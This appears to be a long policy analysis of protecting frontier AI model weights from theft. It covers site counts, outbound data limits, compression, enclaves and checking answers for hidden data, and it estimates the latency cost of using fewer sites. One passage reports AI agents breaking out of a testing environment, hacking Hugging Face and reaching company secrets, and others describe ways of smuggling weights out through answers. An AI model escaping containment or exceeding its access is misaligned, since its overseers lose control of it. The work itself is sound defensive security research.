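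| Compromising credentials | Local administrators' accounts | Accounts of the developer's own engineers |
| Undermining access control | Few | Flaws in the encryption or login system that all sites share |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings or forgotten copies at a site | Forgotten copies on research or office machines |
| AI-specific attacks | Few | Flaws in AI software; copying a model through its public interface |
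| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps on a site's links; eavesdropping on its equipment's electrical or radio emissions | Few |
| Unauthorized physical access | Intruders, armed break-ins, military seizure | Laptops taken from employees' homes or hotel rooms |
| Supply chain attacks | Local contractors and building equipment | Chips and software of the same design at every site |
| Human intelligence | Bribery or threats against site staff | Bribery or threats against headquarters staff; pressure from investors |

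Physical attacks have the clearest link to the number of sites. RAND cites burglars who broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. In London, attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on a bank's computers. Thieves can also get in through suppliers of building services, as when hackers entered the US retailer Target's network through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. Each new site adds another perimeter, building, set of power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff, all of which NIST lists among the things a data center operator has to secure besides the computers.

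Eavesdropping on equipment also requires someone or something nearby. RAND reports that many people consider it too slow for stealing a full set of weights, but a thief could use it to capture the much smaller key that decrypts them. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this technique. Even isolated networks leak by accident. One expert told RAND that automated tests on networks holding classified data found unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year.

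Some risks grow with the number of hosts or countries rather than the number of buildings. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A developer with ten sites there could have lost control of all of them in a day. A senior executive at a cloud provider, the kind of insider at issue in the 2025 dispute over Claude's hosts, might also be able to access many of that provider's sites. Closing nine of ten sites rented from one company in one country would hardly change these risks.

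Attacks on the developer don't depend on the number of data centers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI using Claude. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through a contractor's access. The group was able to use the model, which is different from copying its weights. Nothing suggests that either break-in would have been harder if the company had served its models from only three sites.

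A rival can also imitate a model without entering a data center or taking the weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains a new model, often with weaker safeguards, on the answers. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Anthropic identified campaigns of this kind by three Chinese laboratories. Extracting the weights through the public interface is much harder. RAND notes that researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, but its experts' opinions on extracting a whole model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The number of sites doesn't affect either method, because customers use the same interface however many sites serve the model.

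### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that each site has the same yearly probability p that someone steals the weights by attacking that site. Suppose also that there is a yearly probability q of theft by a route that doesn't depend on the number of sites, such as a bribed engineer at headquarters or a flaw in software that every site runs. If these events are independent, the weights stay safe only when the shared attacks fail and the attacks on all n sites fail too. So:

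chance of theft in a year = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

With q at 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly risk at each site (p) | 50 sites | 10 sites | 3 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.5% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 5.3% |

If each site has a 1% risk of theft, going from 50 sites to 3 cuts the overall chance of theft from about 42% to 8%. If each site's risk is 0.1%, the same change cuts it only from about 10% to 5%. These inputs are invented, and the table is not a forecast for any company.

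The comparison is still useful because it shows that a developer would need to know how n × p compares with q, the shared risk. Closing sites helps a great deal when n × p is much larger than q, as in the upper row, where it starts at 50%, ten times q. In the lower row, n × p starts at 5%, equal to q, and closing 47 sites reduces the total risk about as much as eliminating the shared risk would. The total can't fall below q, however many sites a developer closes.

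RAND's report can't supply the missing numbers. It rates the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. A frontier developer has better defenses but faces many attempts, which RAND notes will raise the combined chance of success. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but differed widely about physical access, supply chains, human spies and eavesdropping on equipment, the categories most closely tied to sites. This disagreement makes p the harder of the two numbers to estimate.

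### Fewer sites are also larger sites

The model assumes that p stays the same as sites close. But if a developer closes 47 of its 50 sites without giving up capacity, each remaining site becomes almost 17 times as large and needs many more technicians and chip deliveries. Across all its sites, the developer may still employ nearly as many people whom a spy could bribe and buy just as many components that a supplier could tamper with.

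This can remove much of the benefit. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from things each site has once, such as its perimeter and its landlord, and half comes from staff and equipment, which grow with the site's size. After the closures, each of the three sites would carry a risk of about 8.8%:

0.5% + 0.5% × (50 ÷ 3) ≈ 8.8%

The chance of theft across the fleet would then fall from about 42% to 28%, not to 8%. To lower it further, the developer would also have to cut the number of people and deliveries when it moves to fewer sites, as Comer and Young's design does. Having fewer sites cuts some staff automatically, because each site needs a guard post and a minimum crew whatever its size.

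A few weak sites can account for most of the risk. Suppose 45 of the 50 sites have a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other five have a risk of 5%. With q at 5%, the total risk is about 30%. Closing the five weakest sites reduces it to 9%, while closing the other 45 instead reduces it only to 26%. A developer that wants to reduce theft should therefore close its weakest sites first, and may then have little reason to close the rest. The weakest sites may well be abroad. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centers outside the West because of shortages of energy and permits at home, and considers those sites especially vulnerable.

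The formula also assumes that sites' risks are independent, but developers and cloud providers often copy one design from site to site, so a weakness at one is probably a weakness at the others. In the extreme case, an attack works either at every site or at none. Since a thief needs the weights only once, 50 such sites would be no riskier than one, and with a site risk of 1%, the total risk would be about 6%. Real fleets are somewhere between this case and full independence, so the formula probably overstates how much closing sites reduces the risk.

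### Does the money go further?

A developer with fewer sites can spend more on each. With $500 million a year for site security, it could spend $10 million at each of 50 sites or $167 million at each of three. As an illustration, if doubling the spending at a site halves the risk there, the risk at each of the three sites would fall from 1% to 0.06%, and the total from 7.8% to 5.2%. This further gain is small because the shared risk now makes up nearly all of the total.

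The developer might do about as well by spending part of the savings elsewhere. If it left the risk at each of the three sites at 1% and halved the shared risk to 2.5%, the total would be 5.4%. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends isolating systems from outside networks, strengthening controls on suppliers and restricting employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures would reduce both the shared risk and the risk at each site, and a developer could begin all three without closing any sites, though Rosen warns that they could slow model development.

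A smooth curve probably understates the case for concentrating the money, because many protections come only in large units. For example, a site must pay for a round-the-clock armed guard in full or go without. Strength in one area also doesn't offset a gap in another. Spending $10 million a site might stop criminals but leave every site open to a state, while $167 million a site might pay for the whole set of protections. Skilled people are scarce too. RAND's higher security levels call for staff with experience of state attackers, and a company could assemble three such teams far more easily than fifty.

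IAPS points out that building security in from the start is cheaper than adding it later, so the budget argument is stronger for new hardened sites than for three sites kept from an existing fleet.

### Do a few known sites attract more attacks?

Critics of concentration can reply that attackers will concentrate too. For some kinds of theft, gathering valuables in one place makes that place more tempting. Gold divided among 50 vaults is a smaller prize at each. Weights don't work like this, because every serving site already holds a complete copy. A thief gains as much from one site in a fleet of 50 as from one in a fleet of three. (Sabotage is different, because knocking out one of three sites does far more damage to the service.)

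With fewer sites, attackers can direct more effort at each one. Suppose they had spread their effort evenly over 50 sites, now direct all of it at three, and succeed in proportion to their effort. The yearly risk at each site would rise from 1% to almost 17%, and the chance of a theft from at least one site would be about 42%, slightly higher than before. The three sites would be safer than the fifty only if the risk at each stayed below about 15%.

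A competent attacker would look for the easiest site and concentrate on it rather than spread its effort evenly. Closing the easy sites forces it to attack a hard one, which helps the defender even if the number of attempts stays the same. Secrecy does little to protect a fleet spread across many sites, since nobody can hide a large data center and its power lines.

Still, states will work hard to get into a single well-guarded site. In the Stuxnet operation, which damaged Iran's nuclear program, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz. A developer that keeps its best model at three known campuses should expect similar attempts against each. Closing sites may do very little to stop such an attacker unless the developer also makes the remaining ones much more secure.

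### One less secure copy

RAND's warning about neglected copies follows the same logic as the formula. A developer's safety depends on the security of every copy, so a developer with excellent security on average is still exposed if it neglects one.

RAND's warning concerns backups, files left over from training, and copies that a researcher made for temporary use and forgot, so it does not automatically favor fewer serving sites. In its examples from other industries, thieves stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had kept records of 17.5 million people, and attackers found backups of Uber's user data in a less secure test environment. The copy at a production site is different because the site has guards, logs and an owner. A developer could close 47 such sites and still have its weights stolen from a forgotten backup. To prevent that, it needs a complete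 inventory of copies and a way to detect new ones, however many sites it runs.

But *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, argues that serving is a high-risk phase because it happens on rented, shared and widely scattered hardware. The weights in production copies also stay unchanged over millions of requests, so a thief might be able to collect them piece by piece.

RAND's warning applies most directly to a developer that only partly moves to hardened sites. Suppose it runs a model at three hardened sites with a risk of 0.1% each, but also keeps it in one ordinary cloud region, with a risk of 5%, for an important customer. If q is 5%, including the ordinary region nearly doubles the chance of theft, from 5.3% to about 10%.

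*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in the data center that trained it and "maybe a few other data centers". This is mainly to make monitoring easier, since an inspector checking how people use a model has to watch every place that runs it. Besides limiting the number of locations, the proposal would require extremely strong security around the weights, including against insiders, and another party would have to be able to verify that security.

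### Does AI raise the risk at each site or everywhere?

AI has recently become much better at finding software flaws. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US policy organization ARI, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, while models a year earlier found them in single or double digits. Many such flaws raise q, because one flaw in a widely used program can let an attacker into every site that runs it.

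The number of previously unknown flaws an attacker has also matters. RAND distinguishes an attacker with two from one with 50. Several layers of defense may stop the first, but the second can defeat one layer after another. In 2024 only leading states were likely to have that many, and a single flaw sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. If AI makes flaws cheap to find, more attackers will have one for each layer.

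Encryption is another protection that all sites share. Mehta reports that US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. A thief with that ability could attack the links to every site at once if the developer relied on one of those standards.

AI also raises p, because each separate attempt takes less effort. Just Security describes a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to coordinate attacks on about 30 organizations and broke into "a handful". Few human teams could have worked on so many targets at once. Riley (2026) reported a further step in September, in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*. An attacker with these tools can try every site, local contractor and administrator's account in a fleet and needs only one success. Attackers are much more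 likely to find a misconfigured or late-updated site than they were when searching took expert time.

Sometimes the attacker is the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already implied that frontier models could do this. Such an attack starts inside the developer's network, so using fewer sites doesn't protect against it, though isolating the models from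 the stored weights might.

AI does much less to help an intruder get past a guard or a tamper sensor. It seems likely to raise the shared risk, q, and the digital part of p, the risk at each site, but to leave most of the physical part unchanged. A higher p strengthens the case for closing sites, while a higher q slightly weakens it. If AI tripled q to 15% and left p at 0.1%, the total risk would be 19% with 50 sites and 15% with three, so the closures would cut it by about four percentage points, roughly as before. If AI raised p tenfold to 1% and left q at 5%, they would cut it by about 35 points.

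Defenders can use the same tools, and a fix to shared software protects every site that installs it. The danger is greatest between the discovery of a flaw and the last site's update. Three sites under one operator can probably all install a fix sooner than 50 under several, which gives a small fleet a modest advantage.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights from a serving site?

No public case shows that fewer sites make theft less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the 2026 break-ins described above involved access to company systems, secrets or the use of a model. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cites weren't thefts from serving sites either, because the weights leaked from outsiders who had received them from the companies.

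The clean record is some evidence against the higher of the model's two site risks, 1%. If three developers had each run 50 sites for three years with that site risk and a shared risk of 5%, the chance of no theft would be under 1%. With a site risk of 0.1%, it would be about 40%.

But this calculation assumes that thefts become public. Criminals might well try to sell stolen weights or demand a ransom, which would alert the developer. A state would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice because it would still have its own copy. RAND reports that most operations by advanced attackers persist for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals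 have not stolen weights, but it is weak evidence about states, the attackers that hardened sites are meant to stop.

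## How can a sealed site answer the public without letting the weights out?

A hardened site that serves the public must receive questions and send out answers. An attacker who controlled the machines inside could try to send the weights out by the same route as the answers. The defenses therefore make that route narrow and slow, and close every other way out. No single published design covers all of these defenses for a public service. The draft SL5 standard bars public access, so a developer would have to combine parts of it with RAND's SL4 rules and RAND's 2026 design for inference data centers.

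### A request's path through the defenses

Suppose the user in Lisbon sends a question to a model at such a site. Ordinary servers outside the site can handle the login and billing and pass on only the text, which then reaches an interface at the site's boundary. RAND suggests that an interface for public use accept only text and return only the model's output. It would have no command for reading a file or copying memory. At SL4, the interface uses chips that can't run arbitrary programs, which leaves an attacker very little software to exploit.

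The text then crosses a data diode, the one-way device in RAND's 2026 design. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. The answer leaves through a second diode pointing outward. At SL4, machines also send their logs through a diode to a separate isolated network, where an intruder on the main network can't edit them. The outward diode still carries data out of the building, so it can't stop a theft by itself.

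The chips inside the site run only code that the developer has reviewed and cryptographically signed. RAND's SL4 rules require at least 24 hours to pass before anyone can approve a change to the interface code, so that an intruder with several stolen accounts can't get one approved overnight. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because it depends on so many outside components. Thiergart and colleagues add that reviewing each operation separately is not enough, since individually harmless operations might leak data when combined. They suggest letting the chips run operations only in an approved order, or merging operations into larger units that engineers check as a whole. Chip-level encryption can add further protection.

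On its way out, the answer passes through a hardware limit on how much data can leave.

All these controls apply to the site's official connections, so they achieve little if data can leave some other way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute MIRI, notes that devices that inspect network traffic work only if they intercept nearly all communication. To stop eavesdropping on the equipment's radio and electrical emissions, the draft SL5 standard calls for rooms with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, dedicated power conditioning and no wireless equipment. Racks that run the protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Commercial sites rarely have anything similar. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the think tank Foundation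 for American Innovation that focused on training sites, found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such emissions outside classified settings.

The last layer is the staff. Under the draft standard, people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and two people with the highest internal clearance must be present. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a constant escort. Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, so a spy has to recruit two employees instead of one. Every 13 months, the developer repeats its background checks on staff with the highest clearance. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a leading state's agents, and say that government help may be necessary.

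### How an outbound limit works

A model's weights are so much larger than its answers that a connection can be fast enough to send the answers but too slow to steal the weights. Most secrets are much smaller than weights, and a password or a list of agents can be sent out over almost any connection in a fraction of a second.

The bandwidth limit should be in hardware, because an attacker who controls the site's software could switch off a software limit. RAND's example is a cable with limited bandwidth. The limit must also cover all connections together, since ten slow cables can carry as much as one fast one. Thiergart and colleagues value this control because it works even if nobody notices the attack.

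For SL4, RAND suggests that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should leave in a year, though it says that setting the figure accurately needs more research. For a model of 2 terabytes:

2 TB × 5% = 100 GB a year

100 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.2 KB a second

3.2 KB ÷ 2 bytes per token ≈ 1,600 tokens a second

At that rate, a thief who used the whole connection would need 20 years to remove the weights. But if each user receives 20 tokens a second, the site can answer only 80 people at once. The 56 chips in the *ISER-MoE* experiment handled 2,626 requests at a time.

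Real services send out far more data than RAND's limit would allow. Traffic in and out of inference data centers is often hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which uses a terabyte a day in its main example. For the 2-terabyte model, RAND's limit would be about 0.27 gigabytes a day, roughly 1/3,700 of the traffic in that example.

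A cautious developer would set the limit lower still. A thief may not need the weights at full precision, so RAND advises developers to base their limits on a usable size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also argues that compressing the weights could let a thief extract them much faster. With RAND's tenfold margin, the 2-terabyte model's limit falls to 10 gigabytes a year, enough to serve eight people at once.

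RAND's limit for an isolated SL5 network, 50 gigabytes a month, is looser than its SL4 limit for a model of this size. The isolated network relies on several people to review and approve anything that leaves it, which would be impossible for a public service's answers.

### Why experts disagree about these limits

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about how well limits on outbound data work and how much they harm legitimate use. RAND does not explain why they disagreed, but both sides could be right about different sites. A limit of 3 kilobytes a second might be enough for a site where a few dozen analysts query a model, but it would make a consumer chat service unworkable.

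The draft SL5 standard limits outbound data on the assumption that the protected models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls. The draft doesn't specify the limits, which are to be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers.

It also suggests ways to send less. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, and the site can delete the reasoning and send only the answer. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the boundary, so their traffic doesn't cross it. The protected model can also write only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside to carry it out. A public service could divide some work similarly, with the strong model planning a long piece of software and a weaker one writing most of the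 code. This would help less with a difficult proof, where the user needs the strong model's full answer.

### Fewer sites need looser limits

To keep its public service running, a developer has to set each site's limit on outgoing data at least as high as the site's outgoing traffic. If it moves the same traffic to fewer sites, each site needs a higher limit.

Suppose the whole service sends out B bytes a second, split evenly over n sites, and each site's limit exactly equals its traffic. If the usable weights take up W bytes, the shortest time in which they could leave one site is:

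time = W ÷ (B ÷ n) = n × W ÷ B

The time is proportional to the number of sites. With 1 terabyte of usable weights and a total output of 100 megabytes of text a second, enough for roughly a million people receiving answers at once, the formula gives:

| Sites | Limit at each site | Shortest time to move the weights out of one site |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 MB a second | 5.8 days |
| 10 | 10 MB a second | 28 hours |
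| 3 | 33 MB a second | 8.3 hours |
| 1 | 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours |

Closing sites gives an attacker fewer places to break in, but each remaining site has to send out more data, so an attacker who does get in can steal the weights faster. A security team that took two days to notice and stop a theft would be in time with 50 sites but far too late with three.

These times are minimums because they assume the attacker uses the site's whole outgoing connection. No user of that site would then receive an answer, and the developer would notice very quickly. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to send the weights much more slowly.

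Other simplifications make the table too optimistic. Traffic varies over the day, and a site whose busiest hour is twice its average needs twice the limit, which halves the time. Each site also needs spare capacity in case another fails. If one of three sites fails, the other two must each carry 50% more traffic, and allowing for this cuts the time at three sites from 8.3 hours to about 5.5. With 50 sites, losing one adds only 2% to the traffic at each of the others.

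The advantage of 50 sites also depends on the attacker controlling only one. An attacker who used a shared software flaw to control every site could take a different part of the weights from each, and the minimum time would be 2.8 hours regardless of the number of sites. The wide fleet's tighter limits therefore help mainly against attacks on individual sites, such as a bribed technician or a break-in, which closing sites is also meant to prevent.

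A developer with three sites can recover the lost time by shrinking the answers, dividing each site into smaller parts, or checking the answers for hidden data.

### Shrinking the answers

Ordinary compression programs reduce most text to about a third of its size. Language models can compress it much further because they are good at predicting text. The site and a server outside it run copies of the same small model, which predicts each next token of the answer. The site sends a code that uses very few bits for tokens the small model rated as likely and more for unlikely ones, and the outside server uses its copy to rebuild the exact text. The small model can be one whose theft would do little harm.

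Earlier researchers used this method to reduce text such as Wikipedia articles to about 10% of its size. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, roughly halved the size of compressed AI answers by adapting the small model to particular subjects. They reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by first asking the model to rewrite them concisely, but the user then receives the rewrite instead of the original answer.

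If a developer with three sites compressed its answers to 10% of their original size and tightened its limits on outgoing data to match, the minimum time to get the weights out would rise from 8.3 hours to 3.5 days. At 3%, it would be almost 12 days, twice as long as for 50 sites without compression. Compression takes extra computing, and the tests covered text. A service that sends out many images or videos would probably gain less.

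The same researchers also tested a far more extreme method, modeled on Twenty Questions. A small model outside the site drafts an answer and asks the large model up to ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the replies have to leave the site, and ten of them total ten bits, less than a single ordinary token. The researchers tried this with two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models on problems that only the large one could solve. With ten replies, the small model solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

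Much of this improvement didn't come from the large model. Rinberg and colleagues also had the small model answer its own questions, and it solved 19% of the grade-school math problems that way, compared with 23% using the large model's replies. On problems from AIME, a hard math competition, it solved 11% alone and 7% with the large model's replies. Those replies helped more in geometry, where they raised the share of problems solved from 28% to 37%. Ten bits can carry some useful knowledge, but a customer who pays for the strongest model would often get a much worse answer. Compressing the full answer is more practical for now.

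### Dividing a site into enclaves

The formula depends on how many groups of machines share the traffic, each with its own outbound limit, and one site can hold several groups. A developer could divide each of its three campuses into 17 enclaves, each with its own copies of the weights and its own limit. An attacker who controlled one of the 51 enclaves would need at least 5.9 days to get the weights out, about as long as with 50 sites.

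RAND's SL4 rules allow boundaries this small, and the draft SL5 standard does not rule them out. A large campus already holds enough copies of the weights for every enclave.

In principle, the developer could give each of the 13,900 replicas in the earlier example its own limit, and the minimum time would then be about 4.4 years. But chips that serve a model exchange a lot of data. When prefill and decode run on separate groups of chips, the prefill group has to pass its cache to the decode group, and a tight limit between them would slow the service badly. An enclave therefore has to contain both groups. Very small enclaves would also make it harder to move work from busy chips to idle ones, and each would need its own interface hardware.

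Enclaves help only if breaking into one doesn't give an attacker the others. They need separate administrators, keys and network connections, which a developer might be tempted to merge to save money. Even then, neighboring enclaves share guards and a landlord, so someone who controls the campus has an advantage over someone who controls one of 50 distant sites. Enclaves remove a disadvantage of having few sites, but they don't make few sites better than many, because a developer could also divide each site in a wide fleet into enclaves.

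### Checking answers for hidden data

An outbound limit restricts how much data leaves the site but not what the data contains. To send out the weights without cutting off users, a thief would have to hide pieces of them in normal-looking answers. Filters can catch crude attempts, such as long strings of numbers, but not careful ones.

In their 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues propose having a second, isolated server check the answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the checking server knows the prompt, the seed and the model, it can repeat each choice and should nearly always get the same token. Small rounding differences between machines cause a few mismatches, but an answer with data hidden in it would contain too many. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because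 the server can process the finished text all at once instead of token by token.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information that could be hidden in answers to under 0.5%, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. For a 1-terabyte model with a terabyte of daily traffic, the researchers estimate that this raises the minimum time for a theft from about one day to more than 200. The same factor would raise the 8.3 hours at three sites to about 69 days. This is the largest gain of the three but also the least certain, because the researchers tested only models far smaller than today's frontier models. The checking server also needs the weights, so it has to be inside the protected area and at least as secure as the machines it checks.

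A service that sends millions of answers a day must also keep false alarms very rare, or its staff will start to ignore them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that adds up evidence across answers. The operator can check after every answer and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, the method quickly detected answers produced without regard to the seed, but it missed some slower and more careful leaks within the 250 answers tested.

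Investigators may also want to re-examine traffic later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every wire into and out of a data center that record a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the data. An auditor could then ask for the original data, confirm that it matches the fingerprint and check it for violations. A gateway would also remove information hidden in the timing of messages or in their headers.

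Compression and checking both restrict how much information an answer can carry, so a developer can't simply multiply their gains, but each provides a backup if the other fails. Dividing a site into enclaves multiplies the gain from either one, because fewer answers leave through each exit. With 17 enclaves at each of three sites and answers compressed to 10% of their size, the minimum time to get the weights out would be about 59 days, even if the checking server failed completely.

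None of these measures protects small secrets. An encryption key is only a few dozen bytes, so it could get out in a moment under even the tightest output limit that still allows answers. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a stolen backup, could then decrypt it. The draft SL5 standard therefore requires the chips to keep their keys in dedicated hardware that the rest of the computer can't read.

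## How much slower would distant users find it?

Moving a model to a few hardened sites puts it further from many of its users. This delays each answer, by about a fifth of a second for the most distant users. Most answers already take several seconds, so few people typing questions would notice. The delay would matter more for live speech and some fast agents.

Engineers call the wait for the first piece of an answer the time to first token. *GORGO* (2026), a paper on routing requests between regions, divides it into three parts:

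time to first token = network travel + queueing + prefill

Prefill, or reading the prompt, covers only text that isn't already in the site's cache. Generating the rest of the answer often takes longest. Distance directly affects only network travel time.

### Round trips from Virginia

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. A round trip covers the distance twice, so every 100 kilometers between user and site adds about 1 millisecond. Real trips take longer because cables rarely follow the shortest path and equipment along the way adds delay. Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between its cloud regions, and the table compares its June 2025 figures for Virginia with the theoretical minimum.

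| Virginia to... | Approximate distance | Minimum round trip in fiber | Measured round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 79 ms |
| São Paulo | 7,600 km | 76 ms | 119 ms |
| Sydney | 15,700 km | 157 ms | 201 ms |
| Singapore | 15,500 km | 155 ms | 223 ms |

A user in Lisbon is about as far from Virginia as one in London. A home internet connection also adds delay, but it would do so even if the data center were nearby.

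A developer can shorten the longest round trips by choosing its few sites well. A second site in California would cut the round trip to 141 milliseconds for Sydney and 171 for Singapore. A site in London would help Johannesburg more, since the round trip from there is 219 milliseconds to Virginia and 161 to London.

### A chat answer

Serving users from nearby mattered more for older web services than it does for language models. A server can often prepare a web page in tens of milliseconds, so a 200-millisecond trip would make up most of the wait. Requests to language models often take seconds or tens of seconds, as Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *SkyLB*, a paper on sharing such requests between regions.

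Epoch AI, a research institute, measured the time to first token for several recent models with reasoning switched off. For a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, its fitted curves give 1.3 seconds for GPT-6 Sol, 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.5 for GPT-6 Astra. At 850,000 tokens, the two Sol models took 15 to 17 seconds.

Suppose a user in Singapore attaches a long report to a question for GPT-6 Astra and gets a 500-token answer. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, put the speed of earlier OpenAI flagship models at roughly 65 tokens a second. At that speed, the full answer takes about 10 seconds:

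2.5 s + 500 tokens ÷ 65 tokens a second ≈ 10.2 s

If the nearest site is in Virginia, the first word appears after 2.7 seconds instead of 2.5, and the full answer takes 10.4 seconds to finish, about 2% longer.

Distance matters even less when a model reasons before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the fastest model was GPT-6 Luna at its low setting, which averaged 0.6 minutes per benchmark task. One round trip between Singapore and Virginia would add 0.6% to that. The smallest models are an exception. Tiny Aya Global started its answers in 0.2 seconds, so the same trip would double the wait, but a model that small doesn't need a hardened site.

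### Why a streamed answer pays for distance once

The round trip delays the answer by 0.2 seconds once, not once per token, because the site doesn't wait for one token to arrive before sending the next. At 65 tokens a second, a token leaves Virginia about every 15 milliseconds. The first reaches Singapore roughly 110 milliseconds after it leaves, and the second arrives 15 milliseconds after the first. A user in Singapore sees the text appear at the same speed as someone in Virginia, but slightly later.

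This works because each site holds complete replicas. If a developer split one replica between distant sites, every token would have to cross the network before work on the next could start. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such system generated 11 to 17 tokens a second when the round trip took 80–100 milliseconds, but only 1.2 when it took 200–400. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), sending one token's intermediate results between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds. That was a small share of the running time in an already slow system, but it adds up to a minute over 500 tokens.

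### When a queue matters more than distance

A distant site is sometimes faster than a nearby one. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) timed more than 900,000 very short requests to Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model, across Amazon's cloud regions. Typical requests got the quickest response from a region close to the caller. But for callers in London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceeded, was shortest when they used a region on another continent.

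Network connection times stayed steady throughout, so Martin and Dogar think the most likely cause was queues for busy chips, but they could not see inside Amazon's service to confirm it. Customers who use a global endpoint, such as the Amazon one that *HACO* (2026) describes, may already be getting answers from distant chips without noticing.

In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 data centers in four parts of the world, with round trips of 85 to 280 milliseconds between regions. One scheduler sent requests to the sites with the cleanest electricity without capping their load. Under that scheduler, requests to the largest model tested waited in a queue for an average of 2.9 seconds, about ten times the longest round trip. Schedulers that capped the load at each site kept the average wait to around 0.2 seconds.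 The models were far smaller than frontier models, but a developer that sent the world's requests to three sites with too few chips would create the same kind of queue.

### A live voice conversation

People in conversation usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns, and they notice when the gap grows by a few hundred milliseconds. The round trip between Singapore and Virginia alone takes about as long as a normal pause. If a voice assistant normally starts to reply half a second after the user stops talking, a user in Singapore would wait almost three-quarters of a second at every turn, and a user in London would wait about 0.58 seconds.

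Distance also delays the assistant's response to interruptions. If the user talks over the assistant and only the distant site can stop it, the assistant keeps talking for at least another round trip. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026) lists awkward pauses and clipped interruptions among the problems people hear when the network is slow.

Some users would accept the delay. Willison (2026) quotes Luke Curley, an engineer who worked on similar systems at Discord. Curley would rather wait an extra 200 milliseconds than have the audio system drop part of his question to save time. This preference makes sense for someone dictating a difficult request, but less so for someone practicing a language or phoning a help line.

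### An agent that makes 200 calls

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool on the user's computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Each call has to finish before the next one starts, so the agent pays for the distance every time:

200 calls × 0.2 s = 40 s

How much that matters depends on how long each call and its tools take. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. An average request took 8.8 model calls and 4.3 minutes, or about 29 seconds per call, though a few very long tool runs raise that average. In a typical Codex call, the model took 3.1 seconds to produce its first token and about 3.5 seconds to write 214 tokens.

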